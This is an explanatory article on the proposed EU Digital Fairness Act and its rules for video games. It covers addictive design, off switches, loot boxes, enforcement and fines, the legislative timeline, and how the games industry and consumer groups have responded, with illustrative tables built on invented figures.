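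A third law, the Digital Services Act, already covers some of the same practices. The Commission's 2025 guidelines under the Act say platforms should turn off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for children, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). Micro and small enterprises are exempt, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026).

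A child's protection would depend on the kind of game. The existing guidance may already apply to a large online world where players chat and share what they build, but it would not apply to an offline puzzle game by a small studio. If the KIDS Act did not cover the puzzle game either, a nine-year-old would be protected only by the switch in Article 17, and someone would have to find it for her. Galissaire describes the KIDS Act as another layer on an already dense set of rules, and a small studio would need legal advice to learn which rules apply to it.

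### Defining addictive design

In August 2025, Osborne Clarke wrote that "addictive design" had no official legal definition and did not appear in any EU law, even in the recitals. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says the two new proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions.

Critics object that the definition is circular. Patrick Grady (2026) of ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, including books and television. He also says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction.

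The second objection is weaker for games than for social media. The World Health Organization has included gaming disorder in its classification of diseases since 2019, and defines it as losing control over gaming, giving it priority over other activities and continuing despite harm. But the diagnosis is based on a person's behaviour, so it does not show that daily streaks cause the disorder, or how much of it would disappear without them.

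The objection about circularity is stronger. Three hours of play a day may be excessive for a pupil before an exam and harmless for a retired person, but a publisher's records would show the same playtime for both. A wider definition would not help. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a report from the Commission's research service, describes the practice as design "aimed at captivating attention and maximising user engagement", which could also describe a good game.

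One reply is that the examples let publishers identify many of the features covered, since a publisher can recognise a streak without a theory of addiction. Another is that a vague definition does less harm when the duty attached to it is mild. If a publisher wrongly treats a harmless feature as addictive, adults get an unnecessary switch. Under the KIDS Act, the same mistake could remove the feature from every child's game, so precise wording matters more there.

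Sibony and colleagues report that the Act would also settle whether an authority can challenge a design that only keeps people playing, because Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The authority might be able to challenge the design even if the game has an off switch, because the general bans on manipulation and unfair practices would also apply. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make this explicit so that publishers cannot use the switch as a defence.

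### The off switch and the cookie banner

The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in the Commission's own consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. EDRi had asked for an opt-in for any feature that increases the time or money people spend (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026, *Breaking the extractive digital business model*). The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had wanted some addictive designs on the blacklist.

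Members of Parliament have made similar objections. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat, said that leaving users to turn the features off themselves is not enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens, predicted a new "stupid cookie banner", with people choosing which addictive features to accept each time they open a site or app. She pointed out that technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

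A more basic problem with an off switch is that players need self-control to use it, and the feature may weaken that self-control. As with the loot box switch, a player can turn the feature off in a calm moment, but that choice will last through the final hour of an event only if the player can't turn the feature back on instantly.

Virkkunen, who defended choice for adults at the launch, replies that many adults like streaks for exercising or learning a language, and that the off switch has to be "very visible". Domínguez de Olazábal answers that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended. Both points can apply to the same player, who may like a streak at first and later resent it.

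The comparison with cookie banners is imperfect. Websites show those banners because they need consent before using most tracking cookies. Under Article 17 the features would already be on, so publishers would have no reason to interrupt players. The more likely problem is that the switch to turn the features off would be hard to find in the menus. The opt-in rule that critics prefer would give publishers a reason to ask, and might produce more banners unless the law also limited how often they could ask.

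Other parts of the Act would help with both problems. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules, so an authority could act against a hidden switch. The blacklist entry on repeatedly trying to reverse a user's decision should stop a game from asking a player every evening whether she wants to turn streaks back on. If the entry also covered requests to turn a feature on for the first time, much of the argument against an opt-in rule would no longer apply.

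## Enforcement, fines and the path to becoming law

Each member state now enforces consumer law itself, so an authority in one country can force a game to change its shop while players in a neighbouring country still see the old version. The Act would give all the authorities the same legal text to apply. A parallel proposal, COM(2026) 1120, would replace the EU's regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities and let the Commission bring its own cases.

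### Why the Commission chose a regulation

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each parliament then writes its own version. The 2005 directive on unfair practices therefore has 27 national versions. A regulation applies directly, so courts in Lisbon and Helsinki would apply the same Article 14. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission attributes some of the current legal uncertainty to differing national interpretations.

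The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers enforcement the more important reason for the switch to a regulation. A publisher that misleads players today breaks national law, such as Germany's or Spain's, which the Commission has no power to enforce against companies. The Commission can directly enforce only rules that apply directly, and the memorandum calls the switch "a legal precondition" for central enforcement.

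On that logic, the Commission could not take over every dispute about gems, because the Consumer Rights Directive would remain a directive. If a publisher hid its euro prices and also refused to refund unspent gems within 14 days, the Commission could act on the prices, but national authorities would have to act on the refunds.

Even under a regulation, authorities could still disagree over wording, such as whether a puzzle game is "directed at minors". The disagreement could last until a national court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which usually takes well over a year to answer.

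In DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026), industry groups asked the Commission to pause the Act but called the revision of the cooperation rules "a necessary first step". Separating the two is harder than the letter suggests, because central enforcement requires a directly applicable law. Parliament and the Council could, however, come close to the letter's request by turning the 2005 directive into a regulation and dropping the new digital chapter.

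### From a missing price to an unfair practice

Under the general test in the 2005 directive, an authority must show that a trader fell short of professional diligence and that the practice was likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. If an in-game shop lists an outfit at 800 gems with no euro price, the publisher can dispute both points and commission a survey to show that players would have bought the outfit anyway.

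Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the digital chapter would be unfair in itself, so that survey would be irrelevant. A screenshot of the shop might be most of the evidence. The rule would help the authority less where an article contains its own test. Under Article 13, for example, the authority would still have to show that a personalised price was reasonably likely to cause harm.

Players could benefit too. Since 2022, EU law has entitled consumers harmed by an unfair practice to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, and the blog notes that the new rules would connect to these remedies. A family whose fifteen-year-old bought banned card packs could cite the money spent on them as its loss. A player who bought the unlabelled outfit would have more trouble showing a loss, since it is hard to calculate how much the missing label cost her.

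Consumer organisations can already bring collective actions over breaches of the 2005 directive. They should still be able to do so under the Act because, according to the memorandum, references to the directive in other EU laws would become references to the Act.

### A case against a publisher in Seoul

Suppose a publisher in Seoul runs a football game available in all 27 member states. Its shop shows no euro prices and sells random card packs to accounts registered to fourteen-year-olds. A mother in Porto complains to the Portuguese consumer authority.

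The 2005 directive already applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, including a publisher based outside the EU. The practical difficulty is getting such a publisher to respond. Under the proposed cooperation regulation, companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to deal with national authorities and the Commission, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

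It would probably also alert the CPC Network, since the same shop is open to players across the EU. Today the network can agree on a common position and negotiate changes with the company, as it tried to do with *Star Stable Online*. If the company refuses, national authorities have to act under their own laws. The Commission coordinates such actions but cannot enforce the rules directly, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

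Article 30(4) of the Act would let the Commission investigate and take enforcement action against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current cooperation regulation, from 2017, uses the same term for infringements that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers in at least two thirds of member states (18 countries) with at least two thirds of the EU's population (about 300 million people). If the new regulation keeps this definition, an infringement in almost any popular mobile game could qualify, because publishers usually release the same version across Europe.

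The Commission would still take few of these cases. EUbusiness describes the power as one for large-scale cases with a major impact across the single market, so the Commission would be unlikely to pursue a small studio with 4,000 players in each country. The final text would also need to specify whether the Portuguese authority must stop its investigation when the Commission opens one. Otherwise, the publisher could face two investigations of the same shop.

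A Commission decision could require changes for players in every member state at once. By contrast, the Dutch order over the *Fortnite* shop did not require Epic Games to change anything for players in Belgium.

Enforcement by the Commission may still be slow. The Commission already has similar powers over the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under that law. A game can run several dozen limited-time events in two years. The new cooperation regulation would set deadlines for key steps in cases that national authorities handle together, but EUbusiness mentions none for the Commission's own investigations.

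If a publisher in Seoul ignored the authorities, a fine might be hard to collect. The 2017 regulation requires authorities to have the power to restrict access to an app or website when nothing else works, and the threat of removal from app stores may matter more to a mobile game's publisher than the fine. COM(2026) 1120 would repeal that regulation, so authorities would keep this power only if the new regulation included it.

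### How high a fine could go

Article 35 would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For national authorities in coordinated cases, it would keep the present rule that each country's maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned. A country could set a higher maximum, and the fine in a given case could be below 4%.

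The table uses invented turnovers and assumes that national law sets the maximum at exactly 4%:

| Publisher | Worldwide turnover | Turnover in the states concerned | Commission ceiling | National ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small studio | €2 million | €500,000 | €120,000 | €20,000 |
| Publisher in Seoul | €500 million | €100 million | €30 million | €4 million |
| Large international publisher | €5 billion | €1.2 billion | €300 million | €48 million |

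The Commission's maximum fine for the publisher in Seoul would be seven and a half times the national maximum, mainly because most of its players live outside Europe. For a publisher with all its sales in the countries concerned, it would be only one and a half times the national maximum.

The difference affects whether breaking the rules is profitable. Suppose the publisher in Seoul earns €3 million a year from selling card packs to European minors and an investigation takes two years. Of the €6 million earned in that time, the publisher would keep €2 million even after the highest national fine, unless it also had to compensate players. If the fine could reach €30 million, the publisher would risk losing far more than it had earned.

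If an authority cannot find out a company's turnover, the maximum fine under national law would have to be at least €2 million. The small studio would have good reason to hand over its accounts, since €2 million equals its annual turnover. The large publisher could gain by withholding its accounts if a country set the maximum at exactly €2 million, because it would otherwise face a fine of up to €48 million. A court would probably not tolerate that, and the authority could request sales figures from app stores.

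Fines are usually far below the ceiling. The 2005 directive lists factors for authorities to consider, including how serious and long-lasting the infringement was, what the trader gained and what it did to repair the harm. The Dutch fine on Epic was about €1.1 million, although the company's chief executive testified in court that its 2020 revenue was $5.1 billion. The 6% ceiling is a poor guide to what a typical publisher would pay, but it strengthens the Commission's position when it negotiates changes to a shop.

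### What Parliament and the Council do next

The Act follows the ordinary legislative procedure. A committee of the European Parliament appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's changes and leads the negotiations, and Parliament then votes on a position. In the Council, officials from the member states work through the text article by article. Ministers need a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues, before they formally adopt the law.

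The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection will probably lead the Parliament's work on the planned law. It held a first hearing on the law on 26 January 2026, according to the French news site Electron Libre. The Parliament does not appear to have named a rapporteur yet.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025), members of that committee told McGrath in April 2025 that they hoped the proposal would come no later than the third quarter of 2026, and stressed the protection of children. The Commission missed that date by about six weeks. Members such as Katarina Barley and the Greens' negotiator, Kim van Sparrentak, already consider the off switch in Article 17 too weak, so amendments to tighten it seem certain.

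National governments have said less about their positions. In conclusions adopted on 26 February 2026, the Council recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps" in consumer law. A government could support that wording and still oppose a ban on pay-to-win purchases. Spain has gone further and asked for EU limits on loot boxes. Neither Parliament nor the Council has a formal position on the proposal.

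The game rules are also a small part of what ministers will negotiate, because the Act would replace the whole 2005 directive. That includes its treatment of financial services and doorstep selling, on which some countries have kept stricter national rules. A government that cares mostly about those areas could concede on loot boxes to get what it wants there, and one that cares mostly about loot boxes could concede on the other areas.

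### When the rules could apply

The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. The 2005 directive took about as long to adopt, and the AI Act took more than three years. If the Digital Fairness Act takes 18 to 24 months, it would enter into force between May and November 2028. Businesses would then have 12 months under Article 40, so the game rules would start to apply between May and November 2029.

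A reasonable guess is that the rules will start to apply in the second half of 2029. The next European elections, due in June 2029, give negotiators a reason to finish before the campaign starts. If they don't, the new Parliament can continue the work, but with new members and perhaps a new rapporteur, and the rules might not apply before 2031.

The cooperation regulation has to pass separately. If it passed later than the Act, national authorities could enforce the game rules as soon as they applied, but the Commission would not have its own powers until the regulation took effect. The companion directive on simplification could take even longer because member states would have to write it into national law. EUbusiness reports that the directive would simplify the information publishers must give before repeat in-app purchases. A studio might therefore have to rebuild its shop for the Act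 and again for the directive.

### Twelve months to rebuild a game

According to the blog, 12 months is short for a law that requires so many businesses to redesign their interfaces. The General Data Protection Regulation gave companies two years, and the Digital Services Act gave most of them 15 months.

For a studio with one free-to-play game, adding the price label may be the easiest change. The studio would also have to connect its shop to a record of which players are minors, remove certain purchases for those players, build an approval process for their parents and add off switches that work on every device. Then it would have to test whether the game is still playable without the purchases. If the designers set a level's difficulty assuming that many players would buy extra moves, they may need to redesign it. Changes on consoles also have to pass the manufacturer's checks before release.

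A publisher with 30 older games may have no programmers left who know the code for some of them. Making such a game comply with the act could cost more than the game earns in Europe in a year, so the publisher might close it there instead.

Studios would have more than the 12 months to prepare, because negotiators normally announce a political agreement several months before the law appears in the EU's Official Journal, and the wording rarely changes much after that. A large publisher can start work when the agreement is announced. A small studio may prefer to wait for official guidance on questions such as which games are directed at minors, and that guidance could easily arrive halfway through the 12 months.

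### Games and balances from before the start date

Published accounts of the Act mention no exemption for games already running. The rules concern what a trader offers and displays, so a game from 2015 would need euro prices from the first day the Act applies, just like a new release. Selling a loot box to a minor before that day would not breach Article 15.

Unopened boxes are less straightforward. If a sixteen-year-old bought ten card packs the week before and saved them, the publisher would no longer be offering him anything when he opened them. Letting him open them seems fairer, but an inspector who saw a minor opening paid packs might at first assume an infringement.

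The effect on old balances depends largely on whether the default for minors would block spending as well as new purchases. EU courts generally apply new rules to the future effects of earlier transactions unless the law provides otherwise, so a ban on spending could cover gems bought years before. The publisher would then be holding money for gems the player can't use, and families would reasonably ask for refunds.

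A transitional clause could prevent this by letting minors spend old balances for, say, six months. It would need a cut-off date, because a publisher could otherwise run a sale on large packs in the final week before the Act applied. Counting only gems that the player held when the Act entered into force, a year before it applied, would remove that incentive.

### Stop Killing Games and the closure of online games

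When a publisher switches off the servers of an online game, players can lose the game and everything they bought in it. Stop Killing Games, a campaign launched by the YouTuber Ross Scott in 2024, wants publishers to leave games playable after support ends. Depending on the game, the publisher could do this by adding an offline mode or releasing software that lets players run their own servers.

The Stop Killing Games campaign collected more than a million signatures on a petition to the EU and got a hearing in the Parliament, but the Commission declined in June 2026 to propose binding rules. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) attributes the refusal to copyright, which the Commission saw as an obstacle to such a law. The organisers had expected the refusal and moved to a second plan of amending legislation already in process. According to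 Petrov, they intend to ask members of the Parliament to add end-of-life rules to the Act.

It should be easy to find a member willing to propose an amendment, but much harder to get it into the final law. The Council would also have to accept it, and under the EU treaties the Council generally needs unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes. The Commission often drops its opposition during trilogues, but here it would have to reverse a decision it made only months ago.

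The Act regulates how traders sell, so a duty to tell buyers how long the servers will stay on would fit easily. A duty to keep a game working after the last sale would fit less easily because it concerns the product itself, and it would bring back the copyright argument. The campaign might therefore get a label stating a minimum support period long before it gets a right to an offline version.

Players may not need an amendment to protect them from the worst case, in which a publisher sells a €99.99 gem pack in February without saying that it has already decided to close the game in March. Any buyer would want to know about the closure, and the 2005 directive forbids misleading omissions of that kind. The Act would keep the ban.

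## How the games industry and consumer groups responded

Trade associations and consumer groups had lobbied over the Act for more than a year before the Commission presented it, and their first reactions mostly match their earlier requests. The main games associations want the Commission to reconsider the proposal. The consumer organisation BEUC wants Parliament and the Council to defend it, although BEUC's demands on games go further than the proposal does.

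### What the trade associations want instead

Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation responded on the day of the proposal with a joint statement, quoted by Mobilegamer.biz. They called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and warned that it would be "game over for the European games industry". They predicted fewer games and less choice for millions of players, and denied that the Act would make anyone safer. They asked for an "urgent reassessment" based on proportionality, growth and giving consumers more control.

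The quoted passages contain no replacement wording and don't specify an article to delete. They include praise for PEGI ratings, parental controls and spending tools, so the alternative is presumably the present system, perhaps with improvements. A general demand like this unites companies with different concerns, such as a football game publisher that sells card packs and a puzzle studio that sells extra moves. It will be less useful once members of Parliament need specific text for amendments.

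In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU-Gesetz über digitale Fairness (Digital Fairness Act)* (2025), the German industry association game - Verband der deutschen Games-Branche welcomed digital fairness and simpler rules in principle. It wanted lawmakers to understand established business models first, so that they would not interfere too much with companies' right to run their business or with contracts between publishers and players. It was also sceptical of a second set of rules protecting minors as consumers alongside Germany's existing youth protection law, which it feared the new rules would displace in practice.

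The German ratings body, the USK, has considered in-game purchases and random items in its ratings since 2023, and it rated the football game *EA Sports FC 24* suitable from age 12. Under the Act, a 13-year-old could still play such a game but could not buy its packs until age 18. USK ratings could continue alongside the Act, but the Act would set the minimum age for buying packs.

The German industry association game sent a 23-page paper to members of the Bundestag and several ministries in October 2025 and a shorter one in June 2026. It has reason to lobby in Berlin because the German government will vote on the Act in the Council. On the day the Act was proposed, the association said it would massively weaken the international competitiveness of European games companies.

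The UK government has no vote on the Act. Ukie, the British games industry association, backed Video Games Europe and asked the government not to copy the Act, Mobilegamer.biz reported. Ukie's main objection is that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents, who know their own children. This objection applies more to loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases than to virtual currency, which parents could still approve.

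Britain has tried something close to what Ukie prefers. In 2022 the government chose not to legislate on loot boxes and left the matter to the industry. Ukie published eleven principles the following year, including one that calls for technical controls to stop under-18s from getting paid loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation on the Apple App Store* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) examined the highest-grossing iPhone games and found that most of those with loot boxes did not follow the rules it tested. Parental choice may still be the better principle, but a voluntary version of it has done little so far in the mobile games where people spend most.

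### Supercell and King

Ilkka Paananen, the chief executive of Supercell, had warned in 2025 that tighter rules on in-game currencies could "deliver a critical blow" to European games companies. Paananen responded to the proposal on LinkedIn, writing that the Act would hurt the consumers it is meant to protect. Paananen argued that the small minority who pay keep the games free for everyone else, so making it harder for them to pay leads to "fewer free games for everyone".

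King's president, Todd Green, complained mostly that parts of the proposal add to uncertainty instead of resolving it. He added that Europe has more than 1,000 studios that make only mobile games, many of them small and independent.

Better drafting, such as a list of the purchases that Article 16 covers, could answer most of Green's complaint. It would not resolve Paananen's objection, which is about what happens to a free game when some of its sales stop.

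Supercell and King both have a lot at stake, since their best-known games sell faster progress. Neither is typical of the small independent businesses that Green described. A consortium led by China's Tencent bought a majority of Supercell in 2016, and Microsoft acquired King in 2023 when it bought Activision Blizzard. Their ownership makes the contrast between European studios and large foreign companies less clear, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

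### Allies outside the games industry

Before the proposal came out, 22 organisations, including Video Games Europe, signed an open letter asking the Commission to avoid excessive regulation. Steininger took the letter as a sign that others shared the games associations' concerns.

In an earlier letter, which DigitalEurope published in March 2026, associations representing European and international businesses across several sectors accused the Commission of contradicting its promises to simplify EU rules and make companies more competitive. On the day of the proposal, SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses of every kind, called the compliance burden heavy and the simplification "very light" in a press release carried by EUbusiness. It also warned that overlapping requirements would create legal uncertainty and costs for small firms.

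These allies are useful to the games industry because a member of Parliament with no interest in games may still listen to shopkeepers and software companies. But they may be unreliable. A retailers' association has no reason to care about card packs, and it might accept a loot box ban if that helped it get fewer rules on discounts or subscriptions. A campaign against the whole Act also makes it easy for lawmakers to compromise by softening the general rules and keeping the ones on children, which are hard to oppose in public.

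### Support from within the industry

Some people in the industry partly support new rules. On The Scottish Games Network's website, Brian Baglow criticised much of the proposal but also blamed a handful of aggressive operators who create artificial obstacles and push players to spend more. He complained that regulators rarely distinguish these companies from thoughtful small studios, and that the industry has no clear way to do so itself. An industry-wide label for fair design could fill that gap, but it would protect honest studios from investigation only if authorities trusted it. That would probably require someone outside the industry to check the games.

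The Working Group on Gaming and Regulation, which has met weekly since September 2024, brings together industry representatives, civil society researchers and regulators. Its *Feedback to the European Commission’s Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) welcomed the initiative but preferred clarifying and enforcing existing rules to adding new ones. This position falls between those of the joint statement and BEUC. It is easier to defend for price labels, where authorities already claim a legal basis, than for loot boxes, which no EU rule directly addresses.

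Studios that sell complete games have little commercial reason to worry about the Act. The Belgian studio Larian sold *Baldur's Gate 3* without an in-game shop, so the rules on currency, loot boxes and pay-to-win would hardly have affected the game. Such studios might gain if teenagers spent less on card packs and had more left for new games. The trade associations' position may therefore not reflect the interests of every European developer, but this does not show that those studios support the Act.

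### What BEUC and national consumer groups want

BEUC's press release *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supported the Act the day before it was proposed. Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, called the Act a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of the time and money they spend online, and counted on Parliament and the Council to "stand firm" behind its objective. His examples were subscriptions that are hard to cancel, unclear ticket prices, low-stock warnings and influencers. The only reference to games was a mention of virtual currencies that hide prices.

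The examples suit an organisation that needs broad support, because nearly everyone has struggled with a subscription. But the choice also means that BEUC, like the industry, has many other things to negotiate for. On games, it has asked for much more than the Commission proposed, including a ban on paid loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases for all ages and an end to paid virtual currencies. Pressing for all of this may help expose to amendment a text that BEUC otherwise wants to protect. Members of Parliament who already find the proposal too weak could propose the stricter rules instead, which would let BEUC defend the Commission's text as the minimum.

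BEUC's evidence for the Act as a whole includes a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one dark pattern. A single minor one, such as a pre-ticked newsletter box, is enough to count, though it does less damage than a hidden price. The national authorities' cases and BEUC's comparison of the most-played titles are better evidence about games.

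National consumer groups have mostly worked through BEUC, as in the 2024 complaint about in-game currencies. But the Norwegian Consumer Council suggested banning the currencies before BEUC did, and the German federation vzbv has brought its own cases under existing law. The Act would make such cases easier to win where a euro price is missing, but not where the sizes of currency packs don't match item prices.

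Businesses and consumer groups agree on one part of the package, the revision of the rules on cooperation between consumer authorities. In May 2025 BEUC signed a joint statement supporting it with BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce, two of the main business associations in Brussels. Enforcement also helps companies that follow the rules, because a publisher that labels its prices loses sales to one that doesn't.

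In *„Digital Fairness Act“ der EU*, a commentary published on 12 November, Svenja Bergt (2026) of the German daily taz called the proposals sensible but nowhere near enough to solve the underlying problem. According to the picture caption, companies will go on tracking users and the Act is, on balance, a gift to business. In games, that criticism applies best to personalised offers, which publishers could still base on most adults' play history.

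### Children's rights

According to the European Commission, the co-chairs of a special panel on child safety online also described the Act and the new enforcement rules as a key opportunity to make the protection of children and adolescents central to EU consumer law.

Children's organisations often judge such laws by General Comment No. 25, a 2021 document on children's rights online from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, helped the committee prepare it. In it, the committee asks governments to prohibit the profiling or targeting of children of any age for commercial purposes. Article 12 of the Act would nearly meet that standard for advertising to known minors. However, it may not cover offers in a publisher's own shop, which by the committee's standard is the Act's clearest gap for children who play games.

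The same comment recognises children's right to culture, leisure and play in digital spaces. If publishers responded to the Act by closing suitable games to under-18s, as Riot Games did in Brazil, children would be safer from loot boxes but would lose opportunities for play that the committee wants to protect. Children's groups and the industry therefore share an interest in wording that lets publishers remove loot box purchases for children and still allow them to play.

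### What the €13.7 billion covers

The Commission estimates that the Act would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or up to about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

The estimate is noticeably larger than the Commission's 2024 figure of €7.9 billion a year for harm from unfair online practices. Because a law cannot save people more than they lose, the newer figure must cover more practices or use different data or methods. Any of these could be justified, but the two figures are not comparable without knowing which applies.

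Games can account for only part of the €13.7 billion saving. Europeans spend around $12 billion a year on in-game purchases, so even ending all of that spending would save less than €13.7 billion unless the euro fell below 88 US cents. Published accounts of the Commission's impact assessment include no separate estimate of what players would save or what games companies would pay to comply.

But the Commission did consider the cost to companies at least once, when it rejected turning off addictive features by default for everyone. It also dropped a general ban on exploitative personalised advertising, so the games industry has received more of what it wanted than "game over" suggests.

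Money saved is also a poor measure of how much better off people are. Suppose a ban stops a fifteen-year-old from spending €20 on card packs. If she would have regretted the purchase the next day, the ban is worth about €20 to her. If she would have enjoyed the packs as much as a €20 concert ticket, she loses something she valued as much as the money, so she gains almost nothing. For a heavy spender, the purchase price can understate the harm because it leaves out overdraft fees and arguments at home.

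### What the industry might lose

The joint statement and the executives' posts, as Mobilegamer.biz quoted them, contain no estimate of lost revenue or jobs. The available figures describe the size of the industry. Freshfields cites a Commission study that valued the European video games market at €23.48 billion in revenue in 2022. That figure includes revenue from games without in-game purchases and revenue that went to publishers in America and Asia. Green's count of more than 1,000 mobile studios doesn't separate those that sell extra moves from those that rely on advertising.

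Estimating the lost sales would require knowing how much of the spending comes from players the bans would affect, how much of that goes on banned purchases, and how much of the blocked money those players would instead spend on other things in games.

Little is public about how much of the industry's European revenue comes from minors. Tencent reported that under-18s accounted for just under 5% of receipts from its games in China in September 2020. The European share could be higher, because China already limited how much minors could spend. Tencent may also have undercounted minors' spending, since a child who plays on a parent's account counts as an adult. The share also differs widely between a children's game like *Star Stable Online* and a strategy game for adults.

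The following table applies three sets of invented assumptions to the $12 billion:

| | Small loss from minors | Large loss from minors | Publishers remove the purchases for everyone in games rated below 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected players' share of spending | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Part of that spent on banned purchases | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Part that players don't spend elsewhere in games | 50% | 75% | 50% |
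| Lost sales | 1.5%, or $180 million | 9%, or $1.08 billion | 24%, or $2.88 billion |

The third result is sixteen times the first. Most of that difference comes from whether the bans reach adults in practice, not from how children spend. The industry's alarm would be understandable if a rating below 18 were enough to make a game "directed at minors" and publishers found it too hard to confirm who is an adult. If publishers only had to remove purchases from the accounts of known minors, "game over" would greatly exaggerate the effect on the industry as a whole, though perhaps not on a studio whose players are mostly children.

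The table leaves out the cost of rebuilding games and the spending lost if adults buy less because of price labels or off switches. It also counts all the money players spend, including the share that doesn't reach publishers. An app store may take up to 30%, so Apple and Google would bear some of the loss.

### Whether players would spend the money elsewhere

The car-football game *Rocket League* gives some idea of how much spending might change if games stopped selling random items. In December 2019 its studio, Psyonix, replaced paid random crates with items at fixed prices. Many players complained that the prices were too high, and Psyonix soon lowered them. A publisher can try to earn the same money from fixed prices, but players then see what an item costs, and some will refuse to pay it.

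The other example is Supercell itself, which removed random boxes from *Brawl Stars* in December 2022 and sold more items directly. The company's total revenue fell slightly in 2023, then rose by 77% in 2024 to €2.8 billion, mainly because *Brawl Stars* had become so popular. This shows that a large free-to-play game can do well after giving up its main paid boxes. It does not prove that removing them was harmless, because Supercell also changed much else in the game and brought back random rewards, mostly free ones, in 2023.

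But Supercell could still sell faster progress in *Brawl Stars* to everyone. Article 16 would ban such sales to minors, so most of the money minors spend could move only to purchases such as outfits and expansions, or to other games. Publishers would therefore probably recover less revenue from minors than Supercell could from players in general.

The effect on European jobs also depends on where the remaining money goes. If a teenager in Lyon stops buying packs from an American company and buys a French studio's game instead, the American company loses revenue and employment in France may rise. If she spends the money at the cinema, the games industry loses it but the economy doesn't. A loss estimate that counts every blocked purchase as lost money wouldn't account for either case.

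Measuring the law's effect on jobs after it applies would also be difficult, because studios often close for other reasons. In the week of the proposal, Mobilegamer.biz also reported the apparent closure of Fortis Games, which probably affected more than 400 staff, and 20 job cuts at a Turkish studio owned by the Finnish company Rovio. Some European studios will close in 2029 and 2030 even without the Act, and both sides will be tempted to explain those closures in the way that supports their position.

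### Whether there would be fewer free games

Paananen's warning about free games is plausible because mobile publishers find players by buying advertisements, and they keep buying them as long as a new player brings in more than the advertisement cost.

Suppose a new European player brings in €3.00 on average, counting the many who never pay, and costs €2.90 to attract. If the Act reduces revenue per player by 5%, each new player brings in €2.85 and the publisher loses 5 cents. The publisher would then stop advertising for those players, and the game would shrink much faster than it would from the 5% drop alone. A planned game with equally thin margins might never come out.

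The price of the advertisement would probably not stay at €2.90. Publishers bid against each other for advertising space, and all those selling the affected purchases would bid less. If the price also fell by 5%, to about €2.76, the publisher would make a small profit again and the advertising platforms would bear most of the loss. But shops and banks bid for the same space and would not lower their offers, so the price would probably fall by less than 5%. Some free games would disappear, most probably those that are barely profitable now or depend heavily on young players.

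The 95% of Supercell's players who pay nothing in a given month therefore have an interest in the Act, because they need the publisher to earn enough to keep its games free. That money can come from different kinds of purchase. *Fortnite*, for example, has stayed free for years mainly by selling outfits and battle passes.

### Small European studios and large foreign publishers

Many of the costs of complying with the Act would be about the same however many people play a game. In a hypothetical case where preparing each game costs €100,000, a small studio with one game and €500,000 in European revenue would spend 20% of that revenue. A large publisher with 30 games and €1.2 billion in European revenue would spend €3 million, or 0.25%. Actual figures would differ, but small studios would probably still spend a larger share of their revenue, partly because large publishers can reuse their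 approval systems and age records across games.

Evidence from the GDPR supports the claim about small studios for free-to-play games, but much less for small studios in general. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the law. The fall was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law led about a third of apps to leave Google's store and halved the number of new ones. However, many of the apps that left had few users. The GDPR also applies to almost any app that handles personal data, whereas a studio that sells a €20 game with no in-game shop would have little to do under the Act's game rules.

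The Act would apply to both European and foreign studios when they sell to players in the EU, so neither group would gain an advantage there as long as authorities enforced it equally. European studios may be more exposed, however, because they tend to depend more on their home market. If EU sales fell by 5%, a Finnish studio with 40% of its turnover in the EU would lose 2% of its total turnover, while a Korean publisher with 20% would lose 1%.

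Outside the EU, a European studio could keep selling whatever local law allows. It would be at a disadvantage only if it could not afford separate versions and so applied the European rules everywhere. That again depends more on the studio's size than on where it is based.

Some costs, such as appointing a legal representative in the EU, would fall only on companies based outside the EU. Other duties would burden small teams wherever they are. The Scottish Games Network notes that consumers would have the right to speak to a human customer service representative on request, which is a heavy demand on a three-person team running an online game.

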